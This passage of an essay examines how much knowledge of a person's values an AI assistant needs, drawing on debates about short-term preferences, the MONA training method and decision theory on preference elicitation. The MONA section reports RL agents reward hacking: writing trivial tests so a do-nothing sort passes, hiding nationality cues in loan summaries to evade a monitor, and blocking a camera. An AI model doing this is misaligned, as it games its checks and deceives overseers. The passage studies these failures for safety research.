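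The invented numbers from the fire can illustrate what mild optimization might do. Suppose the pump still always resets time while the mother is inside, but is only 10 times as likely, instead of 1,000 times, to keep an outcome that puts her 100 metres away as one that puts her 30 metres away. The rescue is now ten times as likely as the explosion, although the owner hasn't specified anything more about what matters. The odds change because the pump departs less from the ordinary course of events, in which firefighters carry people out of buildings more often than gas explosions throw them out. Mild optimization wouldn't rule out a fall from the second-storey window, though, since people fairly often leave burning buildings that way.

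In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith puts the limits in the AI's motives. He writes that much of the safety from shaping those motives will come from something like virtue, or a refusal to take certain kinds of action, rather than from the AI caring about the same long-term outcomes as people do. He admits that this leaves some standard worries unresolved, including the "nearest unblocked strategy", in which an AI with long-term goals of its own avoids the forbidden plan and takes the closest one that nobody forbade, as in the fall from the window.

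Yudkowsky gives a very good reason not to hand a short written goal to a system that searches every possible option and can do anything. He gives a much weaker reason to think that an assistant needs the whole value system if it already understands people, works within limits and can ask questions. The argument gets stronger as those conditions stop holding. For example, someone who manages a woman's affairs for ten years after her stroke has wide powers and no one to ask, and almost any of her values could come up in that time.

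### What are resources for?

Wei Dai's argument about resources applies even to an assistant that would never act recklessly. Christiano had suggested that an AI could gather money and influence for people without knowing how they would eventually use these resources. Shah has given gaining influence over the future as an example of one of his own instrumental goals, and Wei Dai replied that an AI could learn this goal narrowly or broadly.

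In the narrow way, the AI learns a list of things its principal finds useful, with a value per gram, pound or hour in each kind of situation it has seen. He thought this would be fairly easy to learn but wouldn't carry over to new situations. In the broad way, the AI learns what a resource is in general, so that in an unfamiliar setting it can identify resources and work out how much of one to give up for another. This would be much more useful, but he doubted that anyone could build it without also teaching the AI something about ends, because comparing two resources in a new situation requires some idea of what they will ultimately be used for.

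Suppose the assistant looking after the woman who had the stroke gets an offer for her house from a developer. She can have a ground-floor flat in the same street or a sum of money. If what she cares about most is staying near her friends, the flat is worth 10 to her. If she would rather live near her daughter in another country, the flat is worth only 2, because somebody would have to sell it again. The money is worth 6 either way. If *p* is the probability that she wants to stay near her friends, the expected value of the flat is:

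10p + 2(1 − p) = 8p + 2

This is more than 6 when *p* is above one half. An assistant that knew only her instrumental goals (keep the roof sound, pay the gas bill) would not know *p*, so it could not calculate the sum. It could look up market prices, but these reflect what other people would pay, and the flat and the money might have the same price. In a really new situation, there may be no market.

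Shah said he was imagining an AI about as good at narrow value learning as a human. Wei Dai thought this assumed too much. People generally have a fairly good idea of what other people ultimately want, and they rely on it to work out someone's smaller goals. A new secretary choosing between two hotels for her boss knows almost nothing about him, but she knows that he sleeps, gets tired and probably misses his children. Human assistants start the job with so much other knowledge that comparisons with good ones can make local knowledge seem more sufficient than it is.

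### A rough idea without a formula

Shah accepted most of this, though he expected the AI to have learned something about terminal values. It could at least predict that people don't want to die, probably want happiness and not suffering, and would like conscious experience to continue. But he didn't expect it to be able to turn this knowledge into a function it could maximize. The knowledge would help it interpret smaller goals, just as the secretary uses what she knows about tired travellers without trying to make her boss's life as good as possible.

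Shah also had no objection to an AI trying to learn his terminal goals, provided it allowed for his not knowing them yet. An AI that was uncertain about someone's long-term goals might try to keep that person's options open. Shah called this speculation and said it would depend on the details of how the value learning worked.

His reply fits the calculation about the flat. The assistant only needs to know whether *p* is above or below one half. If the woman has had lunch with the same four friends every Thursday for years, the assistant can be fairly sure of that without knowing her views on justice, the afterlife or the welfare of insects. Wei Dai himself asked only for "a rough idea" of what resources are for. His argument shows that an assistant limited to instrumental goals (Christiano's original sense of "narrow") would do badly in unfamiliar situations, but not that it needs a complete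 model of a person's values.

How rough the idea can be depends on the choice, though. Nearly everyone shares the terminal values on Shah's list, so they are easy to learn but don't settle many choices between decent options. Both the flat and the money would keep the woman alive and probably happy, so the assistant needed to know about the Thursday lunches to help her choose.

### Narrow for safety, broad for success

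Wei Dai's other argument is about competition, and comes from his exchange with Christiano about whether people can match the strategies of unaligned AI. Christiano hoped they could, based on an argument he credits to the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI systems control 1%. If people split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems and each as good at gaining influence, then by symmetry people should end up with about 99% of the influence over the distant future. People can copy an unaligned AI's methods without sharing its goals, since they can make the same investments and put the money into a different account. Christiano wanted the influence to be *flexible*, meaning that people could decide later what to do with it.

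For this to work, the AI systems on the human side have to be as good at gaining influence as the unaligned ones. Wei Dai doubted that act-based agents would be. He suspected that Christiano, probably unintentionally, was relying on the vagueness of "short-term preferences" by using modest examples, such as the Tuesday appointment, to argue for safety and much broader ones, such as a wish to gain influence over the future, to argue for competitiveness.

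Christiano replied that gaining flexible influence, which the person could use to get what they want, was an even better example of a short-term preference than making money and staying in control of it. He said the modest examples came from designs for one stage of training, in which a new AI learns from an overseer and isn't supposed to become more capable than the overseer. The AI that people eventually use would have learned from an even smarter AI, whose judgments about which resources are useful would draw on everything an unaligned AI knew about the subject. He also meant preferences on reflection. A user may be unable to tell whether they are still in control of a complicated situation, so their preference for staying in control has to be about what they would conclude after thinking it through.

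This means Christiano didn't contradict himself, because he used one phrase for two systems at different stages. But the broader reading weakens the claim that little knowledge is needed. An AI can easily learn that someone wants the off switch to work. Wei Dai pointed out that to serve what that person would want on reflection, it also has to learn how they would want to reflect, and start from an accurate picture of their mind. He didn't think anyone had shown that this was easy. Christiano agreed that the AI would still have to be trying to do the right thing, and thought the plan was most likely to fail there.

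### The cost of respecting mistakes

Wei Dai also thought that the broader reading did not solve a deeper problem. People make many mistakes compared with an ideal planner who shared their goals. An assistant that follows its user's short-term preferences will go along with those mistakes, and will do much worse over the long run than one that understands the user's real goals and plans for them with superhuman skill. It will do worse still if unaligned AI systems exploit the mistakes. He called this "a fundamental tension" between deferring to people and succeeding in the long term.

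He asked, for instance, what would happen if the user didn't realize that some resource was valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that the user and the AI only had to appreciate the argument they were having at that moment. If the user expects the resources that rival systems are collecting to be more useful than those their own AI is collecting, then by the user's own standards their AI should collect them too. Even an AI that understood nothing about its user could look for strategies that are useful for many different long-term goals, and Christiano thought the user's AI should do at least that well.

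Wei Dai answered with the example of a chess game against a superhuman machine. A player may know that the machine is getting the better positions and still be unable to stop it. Their only remedy is to hand every move to their own AI, which plays directly to win and ignores any preferences they have about how to win. This works in chess because winning is all the player wants from the game, and that goal is easy to write down. The equivalent for a person's life would be an AI that directly pursues everything they value, and it would need a nearly complete model of those values.

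Christiano thinks that arrangement is dangerous even if the model is very good, and would rather have the AI get into a good position and ask the person later. So he and Wei Dai agree that relying on local preferences may make an AI less competitive, but they disagree about how much less, and about whether the alternative would be safe enough to use.

Christiano's list of ways in which people might fail to match unaligned AI includes another drawback of relying on a person's continuing guidance. "Do what this human wants" is a short instruction only while the human is there to consult. An opponent could threaten the person's life or persuade them to want something else. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such person to protect. Its machines have weaknesses too, as Christiano says, but a rival can't argue it out of its goal. People could guard against persuasion by talking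 to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but he doubted that they would accept this. An assistant with a full and accurate model of its principal's values would depend less on protecting the principal from harm and persuasion.

The exchange stopped there, with Christiano saying that he wouldn't have time to continue and might be missing something. He had shown that an assistant could pursue flexible influence as a short-term preference, but not how people who can't follow a superhuman strategy would keep real control of an assistant that used one. The goal of flexible influence also doesn't determine what the assistant may give up to get it. Christiano said that the AI should gather resources without sacrificing anything that the user would consider a serious loss, but this requires much of the knowledge that pursuing flexible influence was supposed to make unnecessary. Selling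 the woman's house at the top of the market would increase her savings, which are useful for almost anything, but she may have promised her late husband that she would live there until she died.

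## Can judging one step at a time serve long-run aims?

If an assistant asks the woman who made that promise to her late husband whether to sell the house or mend its roof, she will choose to mend the roof, even if she never mentions the promise. Her preference about this one action already takes the long run into account, as the dieter's preference about candy does. Reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards for its actions, has an exact way to describe how much of the future such a preference can take into account.

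### The Bellman equation

The equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the value Q of taking action *a* in situation *s*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the action leads to, and a′ is any action available there. The max takes the value of the best of those later actions, and E averages over the situations that might result. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average discounted worth of the best next action. The worth of that next action depends in the same way on the one after it, so Q includes all the rewards up to the end.

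Suppose the family moving to another city can either buy a house at once or rent for a year and then buy. The numbers are invented, and γ is 1. Renting first costs them 2, because they move twice, but by the end of the year they know the city and find a house worth 10 to them. If they buy at once, there is a 50% chance that the neighbourhood suits them and the house is worth 10. If it doesn't suit them, they can stay, which is worth 2, or sell and move, which is worth 4 after the costs.

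Q(rent) = −2 + 10 = 8

Q(buy) = 0 + ½ × 10 + ½ × max(2, 4) = 7

Renting is better, although it looks worse at first. A helper who knows only that the parents rank renting above buying will do as well here as one who knows all the numbers. If the parents can rank their options this way in every situation they reach, the helper never needs a separate description of the life they are aiming for.

The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The agent in the paper scores each action by adding the immediate reward to the value that the best possible plan would collect afterward. By always taking the highest-scoring action, the agent follows the best possible plan, even though it is trained to optimize only one step at a time.

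So a series of good steps adds up to a good plan if people judge each step by Q. It may not if they judge by r alone. The parents would be doing this if they bought at once to avoid moving twice. People can also go wrong by assuming they will make the best choices later. A couple might rank a ruin above a finished flat because they intend to restore it, and then never start.

A judge can avoid that mistake by rating each step by how well things would go if she then carried on in her usual way. Farquhar and colleagues show that if her ratings are right, an agent that always takes the step she rates highest will do at least as well as she would and may do better, whereas an agent that copied her perfectly would only match her.

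### What AlphaZero prefers

One reader explained Christiano's "short-term preferences-on-reflection" using AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests before any search. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would make after searching through very many continuations. For a sensible program, this amounts to ranking each move by the probability of winning after it.

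Someone moving the pieces for AlphaZero would need to know only which move to make, not what checkmate is. But AlphaZero itself needs a definition of winning to evaluate continuations. It also has the exact rules of chess, so it can compute what each move makes possible. Parents choosing between two cities have no such rules, and what they count as a good result may change over time.

### Who works out the ranking?

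If the parents rank the steps themselves, the assistant can help them while knowing fairly little about their values. It still has to offer sensible options and understand their answers. The drawback, as Christiano conceded, is that the assistant has only as much foresight as they do.

The parents can't rank everything, though, so the assistant will have to predict some of their rankings. Suppose it has watched them compare forty houses and has learned that they like gardens and short commutes. It then finds half of a farmhouse with a yard shared with another family. The yard may be better than a garden if they wanted their daughter to play with other children, but it's much worse if they wanted somewhere to be alone. The assistant can't predict their ranking without knowing something about why they liked gardens, so it needs some of the knowledge of their values that it seemed able to do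 without.

The assistant still doesn't need a complete model of the family's values to make this prediction. It has to rank the available options correctly, not every future the family will never face. But the ranking of an unfamiliar option can depend on a reason that didn't matter in earlier choices.

### Training an AI on one step at a time

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a training method based on this kind of judgment. Its purpose is to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its immediate reward plus all the rewards it can expect later, so the agent can learn to use one step to set up a trick that pays off several steps afterwards. MONA trains it to take the action that maximizes:

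r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on, which replaces the future-value term in the Bellman equation. The overseer must give this estimate without seeing how the agent's plan turns out, and later rewards don't affect the training of earlier steps. An agent therefore has no incentive to prepare a trick unless the preparation itself looks good to the overseer, but it still has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is.

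Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program earned points for passing the first model's own tests and lost some for length. The researchers told the first model to act like a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

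After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way had learned to cheat. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents scored lower in training but higher on separate, high-quality tests.

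On AXRP, Filan asked David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, why the MONA agent hadn't also written trivial tests, since they were technically correct. Lindner thought the scoring model probably favoured thorough tests a little, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone. If he is right, MONA worked here partly because the scores reflected more about what makes a good test than the instructions specified. The parents' rankings of houses could be useful in the same way, since they may reflect things the parents never thought to mention.

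The second setting used invented loan applications. The agent summarized each one without mentioning nationality, and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most:

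0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat the 70% achievable without using nationality. They learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and a monitor looking for references to nationality hardly ever penalized them. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these agents' scores fell sharply, but the change made no difference to the MONA agents. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, report that the MONA agents reached 70%.

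The third setting was a small grid on which the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the designers intended the agent to push in only one. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took the final rates from data the DeepMind team had released. The agent trained in the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

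The researchers produced the approval in the grid by computing the best way to do the task as intended and using the value of each situation under that plan. This is close to the Bellman argument, and it shows that a good enough ranking can replace a statement of the goal. It doesn't show where the ranking would come from when nobody has already solved the task. The approval didn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random errors, agents that planned only one step ahead did worse, but those that planned somewhat further still did well without cheating.

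### When the approval is itself a prediction

Heath tested having a simple model learn the approval. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time.

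These trials were small, with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly one run per configuration. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval can be safe, and longer training might have made the agent more useful. The result does illustrate that limiting an agent to single steps doesn't make it helpful unless someone or something can rank those steps well.

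Good forecasts aren't enough either. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The overseer could approve only steps that would help her finish the job herself. She could also approve steps that seem useful for the agent to build on, even if she couldn't finish the job, and they expect this to be the right choice in many cases. She could hand the question to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Finally, she could wait for the real result and work back from it, which would turn MONA into ordinary reinforcement learning.

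The market is risky because its traders can predict the agent's score accurately without revealing how the agent will get it. In the loan example, they might notice hidden hints about nationality in the summaries and correctly predict a high score. Similarly, when the team based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the agent again learned to hint at nationality.

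According to Filan, an overseer is in the worst position when they know that a step will lead to a good-looking result but don't see the bad way it gets there. The parents would be in this position if they correctly predicted that an agency would sell their house by June, but didn't know it would hide the damp from buyers. They need a forecaster who knows the housing market and also knows that they would object to hiding the damp.

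Telling the overseer more can also cause problems. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI plans a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. An overseer who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve the plan, but if she doesn't read it, she will be worse at predicting the novel's effects. If she rejects anything she can't assess, the AI can take only steps with quick benefits that are easy to explain.

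### What one-step approval gives up

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning because it doesn't try to maximize the total. This helps when the reward is wrong, as in the three experiments, but hurts when the agent has found a good plan that nobody understands. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, top players at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They advised against using MONA on the AI systems of early 2025 because they thought better monitoring should come first.

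Filan, who follows computer Go, wasn't convinced by the example. He said Lee took the move seriously as soon as he saw it, and that commentators seemed to understand it after some thought. He suggested training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and thought step-by-step approval could produce significantly superhuman play if the judgments were good enough. Lindner said he often recognizes that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he wouldn't have thought of it himself. If that holds more widely, an assistant is limited by what its principal can recognize as good, which is often well beyond what the principal could come up with.

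### Which steps can the family rank?

The Bellman equation also helps to sort the family's decisions. If two actions *a* and *b* lead to the same situation afterwards, the future part of the equation is the same for both, and:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = r(s, a) − r(s, b)

The parents can choose between two moving companies on price and care, because either way they will be in the same house with the same furniture a week later. They can also decide which Saturday to view flats or whether to repaint the hall before selling. An assistant needs almost no view of their life in ten years to help with these decisions.

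They can also rank a step fairly safely if it is easy to undo. If they can get from where one option leaves them to where the other would have left them while losing *c* in value, choosing the first can't make their future more than *c* worse. In an example from a reply under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer who isn't paying attention might let an agent click "Menu" when it should be booking a table, but can approve going back at the next step. Similarly, the family loses a month's rent if they rent the wrong flat. Buying in the wrong neighbourhood loses them more, 6 in the earlier example, because selling up reduces a result worth 10 to one worth 4.

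Other steps lead to different lives and can't be undone with money alone. If the daughter spends four years at one school, her parents can't give her those years again at another. If one parent gives up a career to make the move possible, that parent may not be able to return to it. Even the number of bedrooms could depend on whether the grandmother will one day live with them and whether the parents would want that. The parents can still rank these options, and the assistant can follow the ranking, but the ranking will be only as good as their picture of themselves in ten years.

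The assistant can help by finding out what care costs in each city or asking the grandmother what she wants. But it still has to make some of the long-run judgments itself when it prepares a shortlist of houses. If it stays within the budget by leaving out every house with a spare bedroom, it has in effect predicted that the parents would rank the savings above room for the grandmother. They might, but the assistant can't infer that from their choice of moving company.

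## When does a decision turn on only a few preferences?

The family's choice of moving company depends on price and care, while their choice of house may depend on whether the grandmother will one day live with them. Decision theory has exact ways to tell such cases apart. A preference is *decision-relevant* if it could change which of the available options is best. Most of a person's preferences are irrelevant to any particular choice. Boutilier (2002) points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a system can usually make the best decision for someone without knowing all their preferences. For example, if an outcome can't happen, it doesn't matter what the person thinks of it.

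### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage encountered this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which set out an influential theory of choice under uncertainty. In his theory, a *state* is a way the world might turn out, a *consequence* is something that might happen to the person, and an *act* assigns a consequence to every state. Gaifman and Liu explain these terms in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* with Savage's example of a man finishing an omelet that his wife started making. She has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer to check. To choose for him, a helper would need to know how much he wants a sixth egg, how much he would mind losing the other five, and how he feels about washing a saucer, but not his politics or his retirement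 plans.

Savage's proofs require a person to value some impossible outcomes. His theory lets any consequence occur in any state, so a traveller has to consider arriving by plane on a day when the airline cancels the flight. Gaifman and Liu prove that valuing such outcomes is unnecessary for choices with finitely many consequences. The traveller only needs values for consequences that some act could actually bring about.

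Even losing an omelet has further consequences, though, and how bad they are depends on whether there is bread in the house or the man's new employer is coming to breakfast. Savage therefore began from what he called an extreme idealization, in which a person makes only one decision in their whole life, which is how to live. He thought that people divide this decision into smaller ones, and he wanted to know when the smaller ones are sound.

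*サヴェジ基礎論における術語Worldについて(9)* (園, 2000) goes paragraph by paragraph through a passage by Savage that includes an example about a man called Jones. Jones can spend $1,000 on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. His preference depends on what he expects to happen later, even though the three results look certain. The convertible is more fragile, which is worth putting up with only if he gets the long holiday in the sun he hopes for. He wouldn't buy either car if he expected someone in his family to fall ill. If he feared high inflation, he would be glad to have exchanged the cash for almost anything durable.

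Savage called a simplified setting like this a *small world*. Its consequences are really acts in the larger world, since owning the convertible can turn out in many ways. Among his conditions for a fully satisfactory small world, which he called a *microcosm*, was that for each such consequence *f*:

U(f) = E(f)

The left side is the value Jones gives to owning the convertible when he compares it with the sedan and the cash. The right side is his expected utility from everything that might follow from owning it. If Jones has worked out the left side correctly, an assistant can use his number and ignore his holidays, but if it has to work out the number itself, it needs to know about the holidays too.

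According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world people can always look before they leap, but in a large one they have to cross some bridges when they come to them. The economist Binmore (2017) notes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. Savage also admitted that he found it hard to say how people arrive at small worlds or what justifies them.

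### Preferences that cancel

Options usually differ in several respects, or *attributes*, such as price and departure time. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described when people can consider some attributes separately from others. A group of attributes is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the person's ranking of its combinations stays the same whatever the other attributes are, as long as those are held fixed. If this is true of every group, then under some technical conditions, and with at least three attributes, a sum can represent the person's preferences:

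u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

Suppose an assistant is choosing between two package trips. They have the same airline, seat, luggage allowance, hotel, room, breakfast, airport transfer and cancellation terms. Trip A leaves at 6 a.m. and costs $300, while trip B leaves at 10 a.m. and costs $360. The difference between them is:

u(B) − u(A) = [u(10 a.m.) − u(6 a.m.)] − [u($300) − u($360)]

The other eight terms cancel because they are the same for both trips. The traveller may have strong opinions about hotel breakfasts, but both trips include the same one. If each of the ten attributes could take three values, there would be 59,049 possible trips, but to choose between these two, the assistant needs to know only whether leaving four hours later is worth $60 to this traveller. The future part of the Bellman equation dropped out for the same reason when the parents compared moving companies.

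Treating utility as a sum is a stronger assumption when chance is involved. Suppose one coin toss gives the traveller either a good hotel and a good flight or a bad hotel and a bad flight. Another gives either a good hotel and a bad flight or a bad hotel and a good flight. Both tosses give an even chance of a good hotel and an even chance of a good flight, so someone whose utility is a sum must be indifferent between them. Many people would take the second, because at least one thing is sure to go well.

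### Preferences that don't cancel

The family's parents are choosing between two flats, and they haven't decided whether to have another child. With invented numbers, the flats might be worth this much to them:

| | Two bedrooms, near work | Three bedrooms, further out |
|---|---|---|
| No more children | 9 | 6 |
| Another child | 3 | 8 |

The flat near work is better by 3 if they have no more children and worse by 5 if they have another. If utility were a sum of one term for the flat and one for the number of children, the gap between the flats would be the same in both rows. The assistant can't rank the flats without some idea of whether they want another child, and it can't learn that from the listings.

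An attribute can also affect a decision when the options share it. Two flats both lack a lift. One is on the ground floor, and the other is on the fourth floor with a wonderful view. The parents would choose the view if both buildings had lifts, but without lifts they would choose the ground floor. An assistant that ignored the lack of a lift because it applied to both flats would choose the wrong one.

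This doesn't mean that everything depends on everything else. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, use *generalized additive* utility, which adds up scores for small groups of attributes instead of single ones. The groups can overlap, as in their example with four attributes:

u(A, B, C, D) = f₁(A, B) + f₂(B, C)

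For the parents, A could be the number of bedrooms, B whether they have another child, C the distance to a primary school and D the colour of the front door. Their plans for children affect both terms, so an assistant should probably ask about them. The colour of the door appears in neither term. But if both flats have three bedrooms and are equally far from the school, each term is the same for both flats whether or not the parents have another child, so the assistant doesn't need to ask about their plans.

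Boutilier and colleagues assume that the system already knows which attributes belong together, and don't say how it would find out. This is a serious gap for an assistant, which has to know that bedrooms have something to do with children before it can tell that a question about children is relevant. Most people know that about families in general, but they wouldn't know that one mother practises the drums and that her hobby affects how thick the walls need to be.

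### What a question is worth

Once an assistant has found a preference that might matter, it has to decide whether learning it is worth the trouble. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gave the standard way to work this out. The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing:

value of information = (expected value of the best choice after learning) − (expected value of the best choice now)

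Suppose an assistant is booking a venue for its principal's birthday dinner. She likes quiet places with probability 0.8. A quiet venue is worth 10 to her if she does and 4 if she doesn't, and a lively one is worth 6 if she likes quiet and 9 if she doesn't. If the assistant chooses now:

EU(quiet) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

EU(lively) = 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.6

It would book the quiet venue and expect 8.8. If it learned her taste beforehand, it could book whichever venue suited her:

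0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8

Knowing is therefore worth 1, and the assistant should ask if the drawbacks of asking add up to less than that. Asking can take her time and effort and, for a birthday, spoil some of the surprise.

Asking is worth less when the assistant is more confident. If it put the probability that the principal likes quiet at 0.95, asking would be worth only 0.25. Asking is worth the most, about 2.2, when that probability is 5/9, because the two venues then look equally good. Asking is also worth less if people sometimes answer wrongly, and Boutilier allows for this in his model. If the principal gives the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps out of politeness, the value of asking falls from 1 to 0.58.

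Some preferences matter a good deal to the principal but don't change what the assistant should choose. Suppose the quiet venue also has the better kitchen, which adds 2 to its value if she cares about food and nothing if she doesn't. With no other information, the quiet venue is worth 10.8 if she cares and 8.8 if she doesn't, and the lively one is worth 6.6 either way. The assistant books the quiet venue in both cases, so the value of knowing her preference about food is 0 for this booking.

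An assistant can go wrong by judging questions one at a time, as Boutilier warns. Suppose it could also book dinner on a boat, worth 12 if she both loves the water and never gets seasick, and 0 otherwise. Each condition is true with probability one half, independently of the other, so the boat has an expected value of 3. Learning that one of them is true raises this only to 6, still below the quiet venue's 8.8. Neither answer alone could change the booking, so an assistant that judged each question separately would give both a value of zero. But one time in four both answers are yes and the boat beats the quiet venue by 3.2, so asking the two questions together is worth 0.8.

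Boutilier's solution is to treat the whole conversation as a single decision problem in which the person's utility function is hidden. At each point, the system can ask a question or stop and choose an option. This makes the calculation much harder, because when judging a question, the system also has to consider the later questions it might lead to.

### When to stop asking

People find questions about their own utilities difficult and tiring, so a practical system also needs a rule for stopping. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used the value of information for both jobs. Their system starts from a probability distribution over utility functions, which it can learn from earlier people in the same situation. It then repeats these steps:

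1. Find the best plan given what it now believes about the person.
2. Estimate how much the person would lose, on average, by following that plan instead of the one that is really best for them.
3. If the expected loss is below a set threshold, recommend the plan and stop.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value of information and update the distribution.

In the birthday example, the expected loss from booking the quiet venue is 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 1, which equals the value of the answer.

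Chajewska and colleagues used prenatal testing as their test case. At the time, a pregnant woman could have one of two tests for Down's syndrome, both of which increased the risk of miscarriage, or neither. She then used any result to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. The best plan depended heavily on how she felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinicians had often used one utility function for everybody, which led them to recommend testing to all women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues thought this rarely suited every woman.

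Chajewska and colleagues studied a decision with 108 possible outcomes, although treating utility as a sum of smaller parts could reduce the numbers needed to 27. A typical question was whether the person would rather live with some condition or take a pill that usually cures it but sometimes kills. Interviewers normally repeat such a question with different odds until the person changes their mind. Chajewska and colleagues' system asks it once and then often moves to another outcome, because it needs to know a value only precisely enough to choose between plans. They proved that, when a person's utilities for different outcomes are independent, the most useful question about an outcome is whether its value is above or below a point where two plans tie.

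The system usually reached a plan close to the best one after a handful of questions when tested on utility functions that other researchers had collected from 51 pregnant women. It tended to overestimate the loss from ending the questions, so it seldom stopped too soon. However, the women didn't answer the system's questions themselves, and 51 is a small sample for learning what women in general want.

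Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues designed a rule for cases where nobody has a trustworthy distribution to start from. *Regret* is the value someone loses by getting one option when another would have been best. The system keeps a set of utility functions that fit everything the person has said so far. For each option *x*, it finds the largest regret that any of these functions *u* and any alternative *x′* could produce:

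MR(x) = max [u(x′) − u(x)]

The system then picks the option with the smallest maximum regret (MR), which is the worst possible loss from choosing that option. This is called the *minimax regret* choice. The system keeps asking questions until that loss falls below a chosen level, though it can also stop when further improvement isn't worth another question.

Without the probability of 0.8, the birthday assistant would know only that its principal might like either kind of venue. If it booked the quiet one and was wrong, she would lose 9 − 4 = 5 points. If it booked the lively one and was wrong, she would lose 10 − 6 = 4. It would therefore book the lively venue, although the assistant that knew the probability preferred the quiet one by more than 2 points. This is why critics call minimax regret too cautious. Boutilier and colleagues answer that people often want a guarantee, and that a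 plan's good average is "cold comfort" to someone for whom it turns out badly. They also expect the caution to matter less as the assistant asks questions that reduce the worst-case loss.

One set of experiments compared several ways of choosing questions in simulated car rentals and house purchases. One method asks about whatever the system is least sure of, and another asks only about features of its current choice and that choice's strongest rival. The second method reduced regret much faster, partly because the first kept asking about combinations that no seller offered. The simulated users always answered accurately, so the experiments show that concentrating on relevant preferences reduces the number of questions needed, but they don't show how well real people would cope with those questions.

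Both stopping rules require a measure of how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. If there is no risk, a complete ranking is enough to pick the best option. But Boutilier and colleagues point out that a partial ranking isn't enough to determine whether a system's choice is nearly as good as the best one or far worse, and therefore whether another question is worthwhile.

The rules also measure loss only within the small world the assistant has been given. Suppose the quiet venue is where the principal's former husband proposed to her. If the assistant has no attribute for that, it may estimate her regret as zero and book the venue without asking.

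### When there is no ranking to learn

So far the principal has had a definite preference that the assistant could discover, but sometimes she may not have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month painting course. She doesn't think either is better. She doesn't find them equally good either, because then adding a day to the holiday would make her prefer it to the course, and it doesn't.

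No single utility function can describe Kay's preferences. Suppose the course scores 10. The six-day holiday must also score 10, since otherwise one of the two would be better. The seven-day holiday is better than the six-day one, so it must score more than 10, which would wrongly make it better than the course. Philosophers call options like these *incommensurable* and preferences like Kay's *incomplete*. Some doubt that such options exist, but there is wide agreement that people often treat options this way, if only because measuring a holiday and a painting course on one scale would be too much work.

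An assistant that kept questioning Kay until its regret was small might never finish, because after each answer some of the remaining functions would still favour the holiday and others the course. More questions are useless, so it should stop. It already knows enough to reject the six-day holiday when the seven-day one is available, and it can leave the rest of the decision to her.

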